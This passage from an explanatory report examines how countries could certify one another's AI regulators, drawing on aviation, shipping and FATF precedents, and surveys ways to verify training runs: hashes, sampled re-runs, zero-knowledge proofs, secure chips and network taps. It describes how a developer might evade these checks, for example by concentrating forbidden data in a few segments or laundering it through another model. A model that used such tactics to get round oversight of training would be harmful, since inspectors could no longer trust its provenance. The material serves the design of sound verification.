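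IAIO auditors would examine the country's laws and its regulator, and probably the results the regulator achieved. In the case of Wren, the invented medical model, they would ask whether country A's law required a licence, whether A's regulator employed people who could read a training log, and what the regulator did when a hospital complained. They would not normally open Wren's training files. The organisation could also keep a register of who owns advanced chips and where they are, which would help it judge whether a country was enforcing the rules.

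Country A could pass all of this while Wren was on sale. Because developers apply for the licence before training, Wren's developer could list its datasets honestly and buy the patient records afterwards. A training standard would therefore need a second check after the run. It would also need rules on consent and raters' pay, since the example licences mainly concern safety and security.

### Why certify states

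The main reason for certifying states is secrecy. Someone who examines a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety may learn how to build its models, and governments would hesitate to give international inspectors that access. Under the IAIO plan, each country's inspectors would examine its own companies. The IAIO would review how each national regulator worked, and would need much less of the regulator's information about the companies. A national regulator can also act quickly when a company breaks the rules, and each country can choose its own legal means of meeting the standard.

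Updating the standards could still expose secrets. If an American company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO should lower its compute threshold, but explaining why would alert the company's rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reasons, and that the IAIO could copy the IAEA's precautions for handling secret intelligence, such as showing it to only a few staff. They admit that states would sometimes keep quiet anyway.

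Many countries could not afford a regulator capable of examining a large training run. The IAIO would monitor companies for any government that asked. That government would still have to impose any penalties itself, and it might be unwilling to punish a large employer.

### Two ways to give the certificate force

In the weaker version of the plan, each member decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. A member could block imports of their AI products, refuse to sell them advanced chips, or both. This leaves a collective-action problem, because all members benefit when uncertified countries lose business, but each would rather let the others bear the cost. Suppose that country A loses its certificate and that Wren saves country B's hospitals $20 million a year. If the other members stop buying from A, A will feel the pressure whether or not B joins in, so B is tempted to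 keep buying.

In the stronger version, a country can get a certificate only if its own law restricts trade with uncertified countries. If B's companies sell $500 million of AI services to other members each year, B would risk $500 million to save $20 million. Trade restrictions also become the default. Members would have to act together to change the rules if they wanted to avoid punishing A, instead of having to agree to punish it each time. Trager and colleagues therefore say that the stronger version reverses the collective-action problem.

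The reversal works only if the IAIO would withdraw B's certificate. Governments on its board may also be buying from A, which would give them a reason to overlook B's purchases. A country with few AI exports would also have little to fear from an import ban, though it might still worry about its supply of chips. Trager and colleagues warn that the stronger version would be harder to launch and that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave. Each departure would shrink the market that a certificate opens, making it more attractive for the next country to leave.

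The proposed import rule is also very broad, since it would cover any goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified country. If a shirt factory used a model from such a country to design a collar, the rule would apparently apply to the shirt, and customs officers could not tell that it did. Drafters would do better to start with AI models and services, whose sellers can at least name the model and say where they trained it.

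### Aircraft and ships

Civil aviation has worked roughly this way for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ban an airline, but countries with large aviation markets can, and several use ICAO's standards to decide which airlines to admit.

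The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started its own country ratings in 1992, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*. Its inspectors assess a country's aviation regulator, not individual airlines. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, Category 1 countries license and oversee airlines in line with ICAO standards, and Category 2 countries do not. A country can be placed in Category 2 because it lacks the necessary laws, or because its regulator lacks essentials such as trained staff or proper inspection procedures.

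On 31 January 2014 the FAA moved India to Category 2, which barred Indian airlines from launching new services to the United States (Centre for Aviation, *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India's aviation safety oversight*). India was one of 16 countries in Category 2, out of 88 assessed, so the FAA was clearly willing to use the rating. India hired more flight inspectors and regained Category 1 in April 2015.

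Airlines from a downgraded country may keep flying their existing American routes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This seems sensible to copy, since a government will be more willing to impose a penalty that doesn't strand its own citizens. If country A lost its AI certificate, B's hospitals could keep their current version of Wren, but A's companies could not sell them a new one.

Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. These figures can't show how much of the gain came from auditing countries, because aircraft, radar and pilot training also improved greatly over those 75 years. Aviation regulators also learn about airliner crashes right away, whereas a model trained on stolen records may work well for years without AI regulators noticing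 the violation.

Shipping has a similar system. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another United Nations agency, audits its member states but relies on ports for enforcement, and they can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. Inspectors can also board and inspect the ship itself, which matters because many owners register their ships in countries far from where they do business, sometimes for the looser rules. AI developers could likewise move their training to a lenient country, but B's officials could not check Wren's training at the border the way a port inspector checks a lifeboat.

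### The Financial Action Task Force's grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other governments review each country's laws and use a list of 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents this kind of peer review as a way to bring countries' AI rules into line without a formal treaty.

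Countries that agree to fix serious weaknesses go on the FATF's list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. High-risk countries go on the black list, and the FATF asks other governments to take precautions against them. On 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and left Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It also put Vietnam, which stayed on the grey list, on notice for slow reform, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

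Foreign banks react to the grey list even though it does not restrict any transaction, because doing business with a listed country means more checks and more risk of trouble with their own regulators. An AI list might work the same way if hospitals, insurers and cloud companies became wary of models from listed countries, even before any government banned them.

Researchers disagree about how much foreign capital listed countries lose. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. They cite several earlier studies that found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP.

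The estimates probably differ partly because the studies set out to measure different things. Banks can see a listing coming and may pull back early. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from these earlier reactions, partly by looking for a sudden drop at the publication date. Their range is lower but still substantial, at $325 million to $650 million of lost inflows in a quarter for a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after countries left the list, perhaps because banks that have cut ties are slow to rebuild them.

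These studies show that listing harms countries, but not that it reduces crime. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's own figures, in which 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But passing a law is easier than catching money launderers, and they accept that the FATF's effect on laundering is hard to assess. Kida and Paetzold also found signs that some of the missing money had moved into informal channels, although most of the fall seemed genuine. A ban on uncertified AI could similarly push some users to secretly download copies of models.

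### Mutual recognition and the "technology passport"

States could also accept each other's certificates without setting up an IAIO. This is called *mutual recognition*, and it has two main forms. Country A might let assessors in country B test products against A's rules, which saves the developer a second assessment. Or A might accept B's own rules as good enough, which requires much more trust. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the first form by letting assessors outside the EU do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU.

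Two countries can make an agreement without waiting for a global standard, but 24 countries would need 276 separate agreements (24 × 23 / 2) to cover every pair. Joint networks avoid the need for so many. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's system, bodies that test electrical products review one another's work, and countries are not allowed to require a product to repeat the same tests.

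Two networks of accreditation bodies, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), already support mutual recognition in many industries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that countries could build on these networks but would first have to extend them to cover AI. Companies would have good reason to support this, since one accepted assessment costs less than several.

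Recognising a foreign certificate doesn't extend what it covers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not attest that any particular system is lawful, so B would learn nothing about the patients' consent by recognising one from Wren's developer.

Few countries seem ready for much cross-border work on AI. One indicator in the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries covers mutual recognition of certificates, dispute settlement and cross-border enforcement of rules. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for these.

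That figure is a weaker measure of mutual recognition than the indicator's name suggests. A country could get the second-highest grade through joint investigations, decisions against foreign AI providers, and either a complaints channel or rules on market access, without recognising any foreign certificates. A country whose accreditation body had signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement, but which had done nothing else on the list, would get the lowest grade. The survey is better evidence that cross-border enforcement is rare than that countries refuse each other's certificates.

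*Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), a Carnegie Council submission to the United Nations, suggests a "technology passport" to "ease assessments across jurisdictions and regulatory landscapes". The passport would accompany the AI system and wouldn't depend on the reputation of the system's home country. The submission mentions the idea in only one sentence and doesn't specify what the passport would contain or who would issue it.

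Other parts of the submission suggest what a passport might contain. Carnegie Council wants a global register of each system's tests, updates and record in use, mainly to help countries that cannot evaluate systems themselves, and a second register for the origins of data, code and models. It also insists that developers should not assess their own systems. A useful passport for Wren could name the exact version, the datasets, the assessor and the standard it met, with a link to the records. B could then check the assessor's accreditation and look for missing datasets. But the passport would still depend on what the people filling it in know and disclose. If A's assessor never saw the broker's invoice, the patient records would be missing from the passport too.

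### A good regulator can miss a bad training run

A country's certificate describes its regulator's general competence, so it gives limited assurance about any one model. Auditing a small sample of the regulator's approvals is likely to expose a careless regulator but will usually miss a careful one's occasional mistakes. Suppose that A's regulator approves 200 training runs in a year and wrongly clears four of them. If IAIO auditors picked ten of the 200 at random and examined them perfectly, they would have only about a 19% chance of finding any of the four. If the regulator had wrongly cleared 60, they would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

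Relying on another country's certification has gone badly wrong in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, one of the world's most respected regulators, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and other countries largely relied on its judgement. Two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, then killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and Europe's regulator carried out its own review before letting the plane fly there again.

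An AI agreement should let B suspend Wren on good evidence, even while A keeps its certificate, and let B ask A's regulator for the files. B might abuse the power to suspend to protect its own software companies, so it should have to publish its evidence and lift the suspension if A's regulator answers that evidence. A country certificate is probably too weak by itself for models that could do irreversible harm, so the parties would also need to check the training run directly.

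### Politics and the cost to poorer countries

A government that votes on other countries' certificates may reward friends and punish rivals. The FATF has struggled with this. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, but Russia was not on its blacklist in October 2026, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Some people will see this as restraint and others as a favour to a powerful country, but either way, members probably did not consider only Russia's banking rules.

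The IAIO could make politically motivated decisions harder by publishing its criteria, its auditors' findings and the country's reply before any vote. It could also let the auditors' findings take effect automatically unless a large majority of the board overruled them. Governments would then have to defend an unusual decision in public. The criteria would remain political, as shown by the dispute over whether training requires copyright owners' consent.

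Rich countries can be listed too. Monaco went on the grey list in June 2024 and stayed there for more than two years, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). But Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of "superficial compliance", in which they adopt rules to satisfy the FATF while their economies suffer. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time.

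An AI list could have the same bias. In the World Internet Conference's survey, high-income countries were better prepared overall, although the sample included only three countries from the two lowest income groups. Just over 40% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for independent verification and continuing review of AI systems. If the IAIO demanded such arrangements from the start, it would probably refuse certificates to many countries only because they lacked money and trained staff.

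The IAIO's offer to monitor companies would help, and so would sharing regulators. Six Eastern Caribbean states already share one aviation authority, but when the FAA downgraded that authority, it restricted airlines from all six. ICAO also helps countries fix the problems it finds. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

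Many poor countries have no company that trains large models, so they would not need a full audit. The FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly or want to fly to the United States, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The IAIO could likewise audit only countries that host large training runs or export AI, and ask the rest only to promise not to host unlicensed training runs. The countries with the largest developers should pay most of the cost, since their companies gain the most from a certificate that lets them sell abroad.

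### Whether the strongest states would accept inspection

The United States does let the FATF inspect it. The FATF published its latest evaluation of the country after a visit in March (FATF, 2026). *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the FATF and two partner bodies found the country was falling short in its efforts against money laundering. The problems included gaps in corporate transparency and in the rules for professionals outside finance, according to *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026).

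The United States weakened its ownership transparency rules even while the FATF was evaluating it. In August 2026, between the FATF's visit and its report, the Treasury permanently exempted American companies from telling it who really owns them, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. The FATF rated the country "Low" on ownership transparency, as it had in 2016, and placed it in "enhanced follow-up", which requires it to report back more often, according to Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. Foreign banks seem very unlikely to cut off American customers as they cut off those in a small grey-listed economy.

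The IAIO would face a harder version of this problem, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers. If it refused to certify the United States under the stronger form of enforcement, every member would have to stop buying new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Most governments would rather weaken the standard than do that. A credible threat would have to be smaller, such as barring new American models from public contracts, and even that would require several large markets to act together.

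Trager and colleagues hope that leading states would accept inspection because their own regulators would keep their companies' secrets. They wrote in 2023, when they thought the leading AI states would probably soon adopt liability for harm and either licensing or something close to it. The United States still has no federal licence for training a model. The White House accord is voluntary, and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on published safety plans. Congress would have to create a regulator with real powers over training before the IAIO had much to certify.

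## Checking a training run without having to trust the developer

Even in a certified country, a developer can leave files out of its log. Computer scientists are therefore developing ways to test the log, so that a developer who lies about a training run is likely to get caught. These methods work best for checking the computation, such as which files the training software read. They reveal much less about whether anybody agreed to the use of those files.

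### Fingerprints and spot checks

The basic procedure relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a dataset without revealing the data. An inspector who later sees the dataset can recompute the hash to check whether the developer has changed anything. Publishing a hash for this purpose is called making a *commitment*.

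An inspection could go like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its code and settings, and the model's starting parameters.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and commits to each copy. These saved models divide the run into segments.
3. After the last commitment, the inspector picks some segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer hands over the model saved at the start of the segment and the data used in it. The inspector checks both against the published hashes, then repeats that part of the training.
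5. The inspector compares the result with the model that the developer saved at the end of the segment. A large difference means that the training did not happen as declared.

The developer has to make its commitments before it learns which segments the inspector will pick. Otherwise it could correct those segments and leave the rest false. The inspector also has to check that the first saved model was untrained and that the last one is the one on sale. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, gives the example of a developer that trains on data it has scraped privately before training on the trust's data. The trust would re-run parts of the training to check that the developer had used no other data.

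The comparison in step 5 cannot demand an exact match, because small variations in how chips carry out the arithmetic make two honest runs end up slightly different. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch as

error = (distance between the re-run model and the reported one) / (average distance the two models moved during the segment).

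If training moved both models 50 units from where they started and they ended up 1 unit apart, the error is 2%. The inspector has to set the error limit high enough for honest runs to pass, so some cheating could pass too. Developers could make their training exactly repeatable, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that the techniques for this can raise costs or change how training normally works.

Re-running the training can support a developer's claim that it used the files on its list, but not that it had the right to use them. A developer can also commit to its safety test results by publishing their hash on the day of the test. It then cannot change the results later without detection, and an inspector can repeat the test on the model saved that day.

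### How many segments to re-run

Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for checking rules on large training runs, rejects the idea as unworkable partly for this reason. Inspectors have to sample instead. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

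1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the inspector re-runs 300. If 1% of the segments are false, the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to about 3%. To have a 95% chance of finding that one segment, the inspector would need to re-run 9,500.

Re-running 300 segments adds only 3% to the compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, this would take about five days on 1,000 modern AI chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. But a developer who knows the formula will put the forbidden data into as few segments as possible. The inspector should therefore sample each stage of training separately, as when sampling documents.

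### Catching data the developer did not declare

Choi and colleagues combine re-running with two checks that need less computation. In one, the developer hashes the dataset, and the hash determines both the model's starting parameters and the order in which training uses the documents. Changing one character in one document would change the whole order. This makes it very hard for a developer to take a finished model and invent a clean dataset that would have produced it.

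The other check uses the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. For each document, the inspector computes

memorisation = (average penalty on unseen documents) − (penalty on this document),

where the penalty is the one that training tries to lower. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Choi and colleagues found that this score was on average highest in the model saved just after the segment containing the document, and then faded. If a developer made up a saved model or skipped much of the declared data, the peak would be missing or weak. Testing 1% of the documents in every segment costs about 1.3% as much as the training run.

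The memorisation test cannot find undeclared data, because the inspector doesn't know which documents to try. When the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment's data, the test showed nothing unusual, but the model's parameters changed more than normal during that segment. An inspector who noticed this could re-run the segment and expose the addition.

A careful developer could cheat by leaving out some declared data to make room for the forbidden data, so that the parameters moved a normal distance. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions of data and so "cannot yet detect copyright violations". It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data from those attempts doesn't exist when training starts. Developers use reinforcement learning for much of their feedback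 training. The method would therefore be a poor way to catch the developer of Wren, the invented medical model, who used the patient records during feedback training.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check much smaller pieces. The software adds an entry to a signed log every time training updates the model, and re-runs a random 1% of the updates. Storing a full copy of the model each time would be impractical, so the software combines the parameters into a smaller set of numbers and hashes those. A developer who altered only a few parameters between updates would almost certainly change this hash. Altering many parameters without changing the hash would be harder and would damage the model more.

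In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. If Wren's developer trained on 100 patient records per update, the 40,000 records would take up 400 updates. Re-running 1% of all updates would then catch at least one of them about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). If the developer packed 4,000 records into each update, they would take up only ten updates, and the chance of catching one would drop to about 10%. A treaty could make this trick harder by requiring developers to explain any update that used far more data than the updates around it.

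The log also lets an outsider check whether a run used a particular piece of text. A hospital, for example, could search for one of its own records. But hashes match only identical text, so the search would probably miss a record that the developer had reworded.

The practical version of the system depends on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory that wants to show it didn't cheat on a benchmark, which is closer to what they had in mind. It is a weak basis for a treaty, because a developer might have help from its country's intelligence agency.

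### Proofs that keep the data secret

An inspector who re-runs training normally sees the data and the model. Developers may refuse this, and patients whose records are in the data might not want it either. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement could be that a training step started from the committed model, used only committed data, and produced the next committed model.

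To make the proof, the developer's software turns the training step into a large set of equations. The proof shows that the developer has numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing the numbers. A common tool for this is the *sumcheck protocol*, which tests a claim about the total of a very long sum. In each round, the checker sends a random number, and the developer's software replies with a short formula that has to fit its previous reply. Each round halves the length of the sum, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. If the claimed total is false, the software will almost certainly fail to keep its replies consistent, because it can't predict the random numbers.

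The main drawback is how long a proof takes to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The figures come from *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system that keeps both the model and the data private. It covers a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. When Xia and colleagues ran the system on a 13-billion-parameter model with a long input, proving one step took 327 seconds. Checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as producing it.

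If proving a training step takes 1,000 times as long as running it, proving every step of a three-month pre-training run would take 250 years on the same hardware. Proving a random 1% of the steps would still take ten times as long as the training. Pre-training also updates the entire model, which makes each step harder to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about proofs for the largest models, but the measured results so far come from much smaller ones.

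Fine-tuning on sensitive data is a much better candidate. Suppose a 13-billion-parameter version of Wren were fine-tuned on a million feedback items, one per step, and each step took 327 seconds to prove. The proofs would take about ten years on one chip, or 38 days on 100 chips. That is expensive, but a company selling to hospitals might be able to afford it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop could check the final proof for a whole run in about a fifth of a second. Xia and colleagues list the model's size in that test as unreported, so it is hard to say how much of an improvement this is.

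Some researchers avoid the computation needed to prove each training step by proving something about the finished model instead. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026), the developer commits to a model before the auditor reveals any test questions, then proves how well that model does on them. The developer therefore can't adjust the model to suit the test. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. An earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters.

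This kind of proof could support claims about a model's conduct or fairness. An auditor could also check for memorised text by submitting a real patient's record and asking for a proof of Wren's penalty on it. A very low penalty would be suspicious, but a normal one would not clear the developer. Liang and colleagues say that their certificate does not guarantee a model's safety or provenance more broadly.

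Proofs of the training itself can support stronger claims about data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the dataset and the model and proves that training on one produced the other. Auditors can then request proven answers to further questions, such as whether the dataset contained any text from a list of books whose authors had opted out. Liang and colleagues give the system's published time as 328 seconds per training step for a model with 3.5 million parameters, so it is unlikely to be practical for a leading model soon.

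Zero-knowledge proofs still reveal the training method, because the checker has to know what procedure the proof is about. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this method is often a trade secret.

### Chips that sign a statement of what they ran

Secure hardware can keep the data private with far less overhead. Some processors and AI chips can run a program inside a protected area, known as a *trusted execution environment*, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key stored inside it. An inspector in another country can check the signature to learn which program ran. If that program also hashed every file it read, the inspector would get a signed list of the training data.

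The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements on an ordinary computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The developer keeps the chips in its own building, so it has plenty of time to attack them. *OVIG* also cites research on attacks against AI work in trusted hardware, and calls this kind of signed evidence "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

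Governments would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. China might suspect that an American company had built a back door into its chips, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese ones. One way to avoid this is to put a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

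If both sides trusted the hardware, it could support claims about which files and code the developer used. It could also show that the developer tested the same model it later sold, or that it ran its filter for illegal material, though not how well the filter worked.

### Measurements from outside the chip

Inspectors can also monitor a data centre with devices outside the chips. A *network tap* copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the developer declared. Power meters are less intrusive. They show roughly how hard the chips are working, which helps inspectors judge whether the declared jobs account for all the data centre's activity.

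The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using taps to collect evidence and having inspectors re-run random samples of it in rooms whose computers have no outside connection. This would let inspectors examine secret data without carrying it away. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup plan if they become practical.

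The tap is useful only if both governments trust it and the computers that analyse its data. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could reliably tell what a chip is doing from power readings alone if a state were trying to mislead them.

Power meters would be almost useless against Wren's developer. One training pass through the 40,000 records would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly a day and a half on a single modern chip. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the pass would use about 35 of them, too few for any meter to detect.

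Outside measurements are better suited to limits on the size of training runs. For example, a treaty could limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a slow link to the outside could still answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently join a much larger training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* has a similar aim and proposes tests to show that a data centre is not training a leading model, without revealing what it is doing instead. Inspectors could not use either approach to check consent, copyright or pay.

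### Six layers of verification

Because each method has weaknesses, a treaty would need several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers that could each provide separate evidence about whether the declared computing followed the rules and whether there was any undeclared computing. The last column below applies these layers to the ethical claims that a training standard might contain.

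| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Ethical claims it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain | Which files and code the developer used |
| Network taps | Trusted devices copy traffic between chips | Needs new equipment and better analysis | Whether the work matched the declared run |
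| Analogue sensors | Power readings test whether the declared work adds up, while trusted computers re-run samples | Needs sensors, trusted computers and more research | Which files the developer used, through re-running |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Close to ready | Any claim, including consent and pay, if someone who knows comes forward |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Relatively simple, with precedents | Any claim, if staff are willing to talk |
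| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and other sources | Already in use for other treaties | Mostly hidden projects, though it may reveal other breaches |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would be safer. They found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around all three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Measures that rely on people are easier to set up than new chips, though a whistleblower programme may fail if the developer shares its secret with only a few loyal employees.

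The plan covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. That scope makes sense for the international security risks it is meant to address, and it avoids spying on every small company, but it would leave out many of the training runs that raise ethical problems. For example, Wren's developer could do its pre-training under full inspection, then train the model on the patient records using a few chips in another building.

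Whistleblowers are particularly valuable for a training standard because they may know things that are not recorded on any computer. An employee at the data broker might know that nobody asked the patients for permission, and a manager at a labelling company might know that it was underpaying its raters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to an American programme for reporting financial wrongdoing, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could copy this and offer asylum to people who report their own government.

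Scher also suggests stationing permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could also search a company's code and training data and report only the violations, which would protect the company's secrets. The inspectors would then have to make sure that the company had submitted all of its code and had not tricked the AI systems.

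### Which approaches are ready

Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and regard them as complementary. They also say that the available methods vary in maturity, which the evidence supports.

Oversight is the most mature way to check a training run. Governments already know how to interview staff, protect whistleblowers and send in auditors, although they have not yet done so under an AI treaty. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside audit trails and hardware checks, and argues that developers' own reports cannot replace outside oversight.

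Proof-based methods are at very different stages of development. Any developer could start publishing hashes now, and re-running works on small and medium-sized models. Zero-knowledge proofs are becoming realistic for fine-tuning but not for pre-training. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. This is correct in principle, but it leaves largely open how much computation it would take to prove a whole training run. It is still encouraging that researchers in China are making the case.

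Secure chips, network taps and trusted data centres need the most work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. It suggests that, with serious effort, checking AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, but say that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. A government that wanted an agreement soon would probably have to accept more inspections.

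All of these timetables assume that inspectors know where the chips are and have permission to check them.

### What a technical proof cannot show about consent and pay

Suppose Wren's developer had listed the broker's files honestly. Every hash would match, every re-run would succeed, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that training had used exactly the listed files, even though the patients had not consented. Someone would still have to check consent separately, because these methods only verify which files were used to train the model.

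When a patient agreed to the use of a record, the hospital could digitally sign the record's hash with its secret key. The developer could then prove that every medical record in the training data carried a valid signature, without revealing the patients' names or illnesses. The 40,000 records from the broker would fail this check because no hospital had signed them.

This would make an inspector's job much easier, but inspectors would still have to contact a sample of patients, because a careless hospital could sign records without asking anyone. The treaty would also have to say who may sign, since a signature would prove very little if the broker could sign for patients.

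A developer could also hide its use of forbidden data by passing the data through another model. It could secretly train a small model on the patient records, have that model write a million invented case notes, and train Wren on those. If it declared the notes as text from another model, re-running Wren's training would reveal nothing wrong. Inspectors would also have to examine the training of the small model and of any other model that had supplied text to it. The chain of models could be long, and the developer may no longer have the records for older ones. A treaty might need to set a date after which text from an unverified model would no longer be acceptable.

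Raters' pay is harder still to prove from a training run, because a rating looks the same in the data whether the rater earned $2 an hour or $20. A labelling company could commit to its payroll each month, which would stop it from rewriting the figures after a complaint, and bank records could confirm that the money arrived. But neither would reveal a supervisor who took a cut in cash, so inspectors would still have to interview the raters.

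## Why training is hard to verify across borders

Hashes, re-runs and secure chips help only inspectors who know about a training run and have permission to examine it. People who suspect a developer of breaking the rules while training a model in another country often have neither that knowledge nor permission.

### Proving where the training took place

In January 2023 Getty Images, a photograph agency with far more money than most copyright owners, sued Stability AI in the English High Court for copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It pursued the claim over training for more than two years. According to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims* by Bird & Bird, the law firm that acted for Stability, Getty alleged that 7.3 million of its works went into the first version and 4.4 million into the second. Stability admitted using at least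 some Getty images, but said that all the training had taken place outside the UK, where UK copyright does not apply.

Getty had no direct evidence of where Stability had done the copying. It asked the court to infer that some of the copying took place in the UK, because Stability was a British company with developers there. In 2023, the claim survived an attempt to have it thrown out. Seven weeks before the trial, Getty tried to add a 28-page account of the training, but the judge ruled that it came too late to be admitted in full. In June 2025, after hearing the witnesses, Getty dropped the training claim. There was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK, according to a passage of the judgment that Wiggin (2025) quotes.

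In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales did not decide whether training on unlicensed pictures infringes UK copyright, because Getty pursued the claim up to closing submissions and then abandoned it. The judge recorded this in her order so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on the claim.

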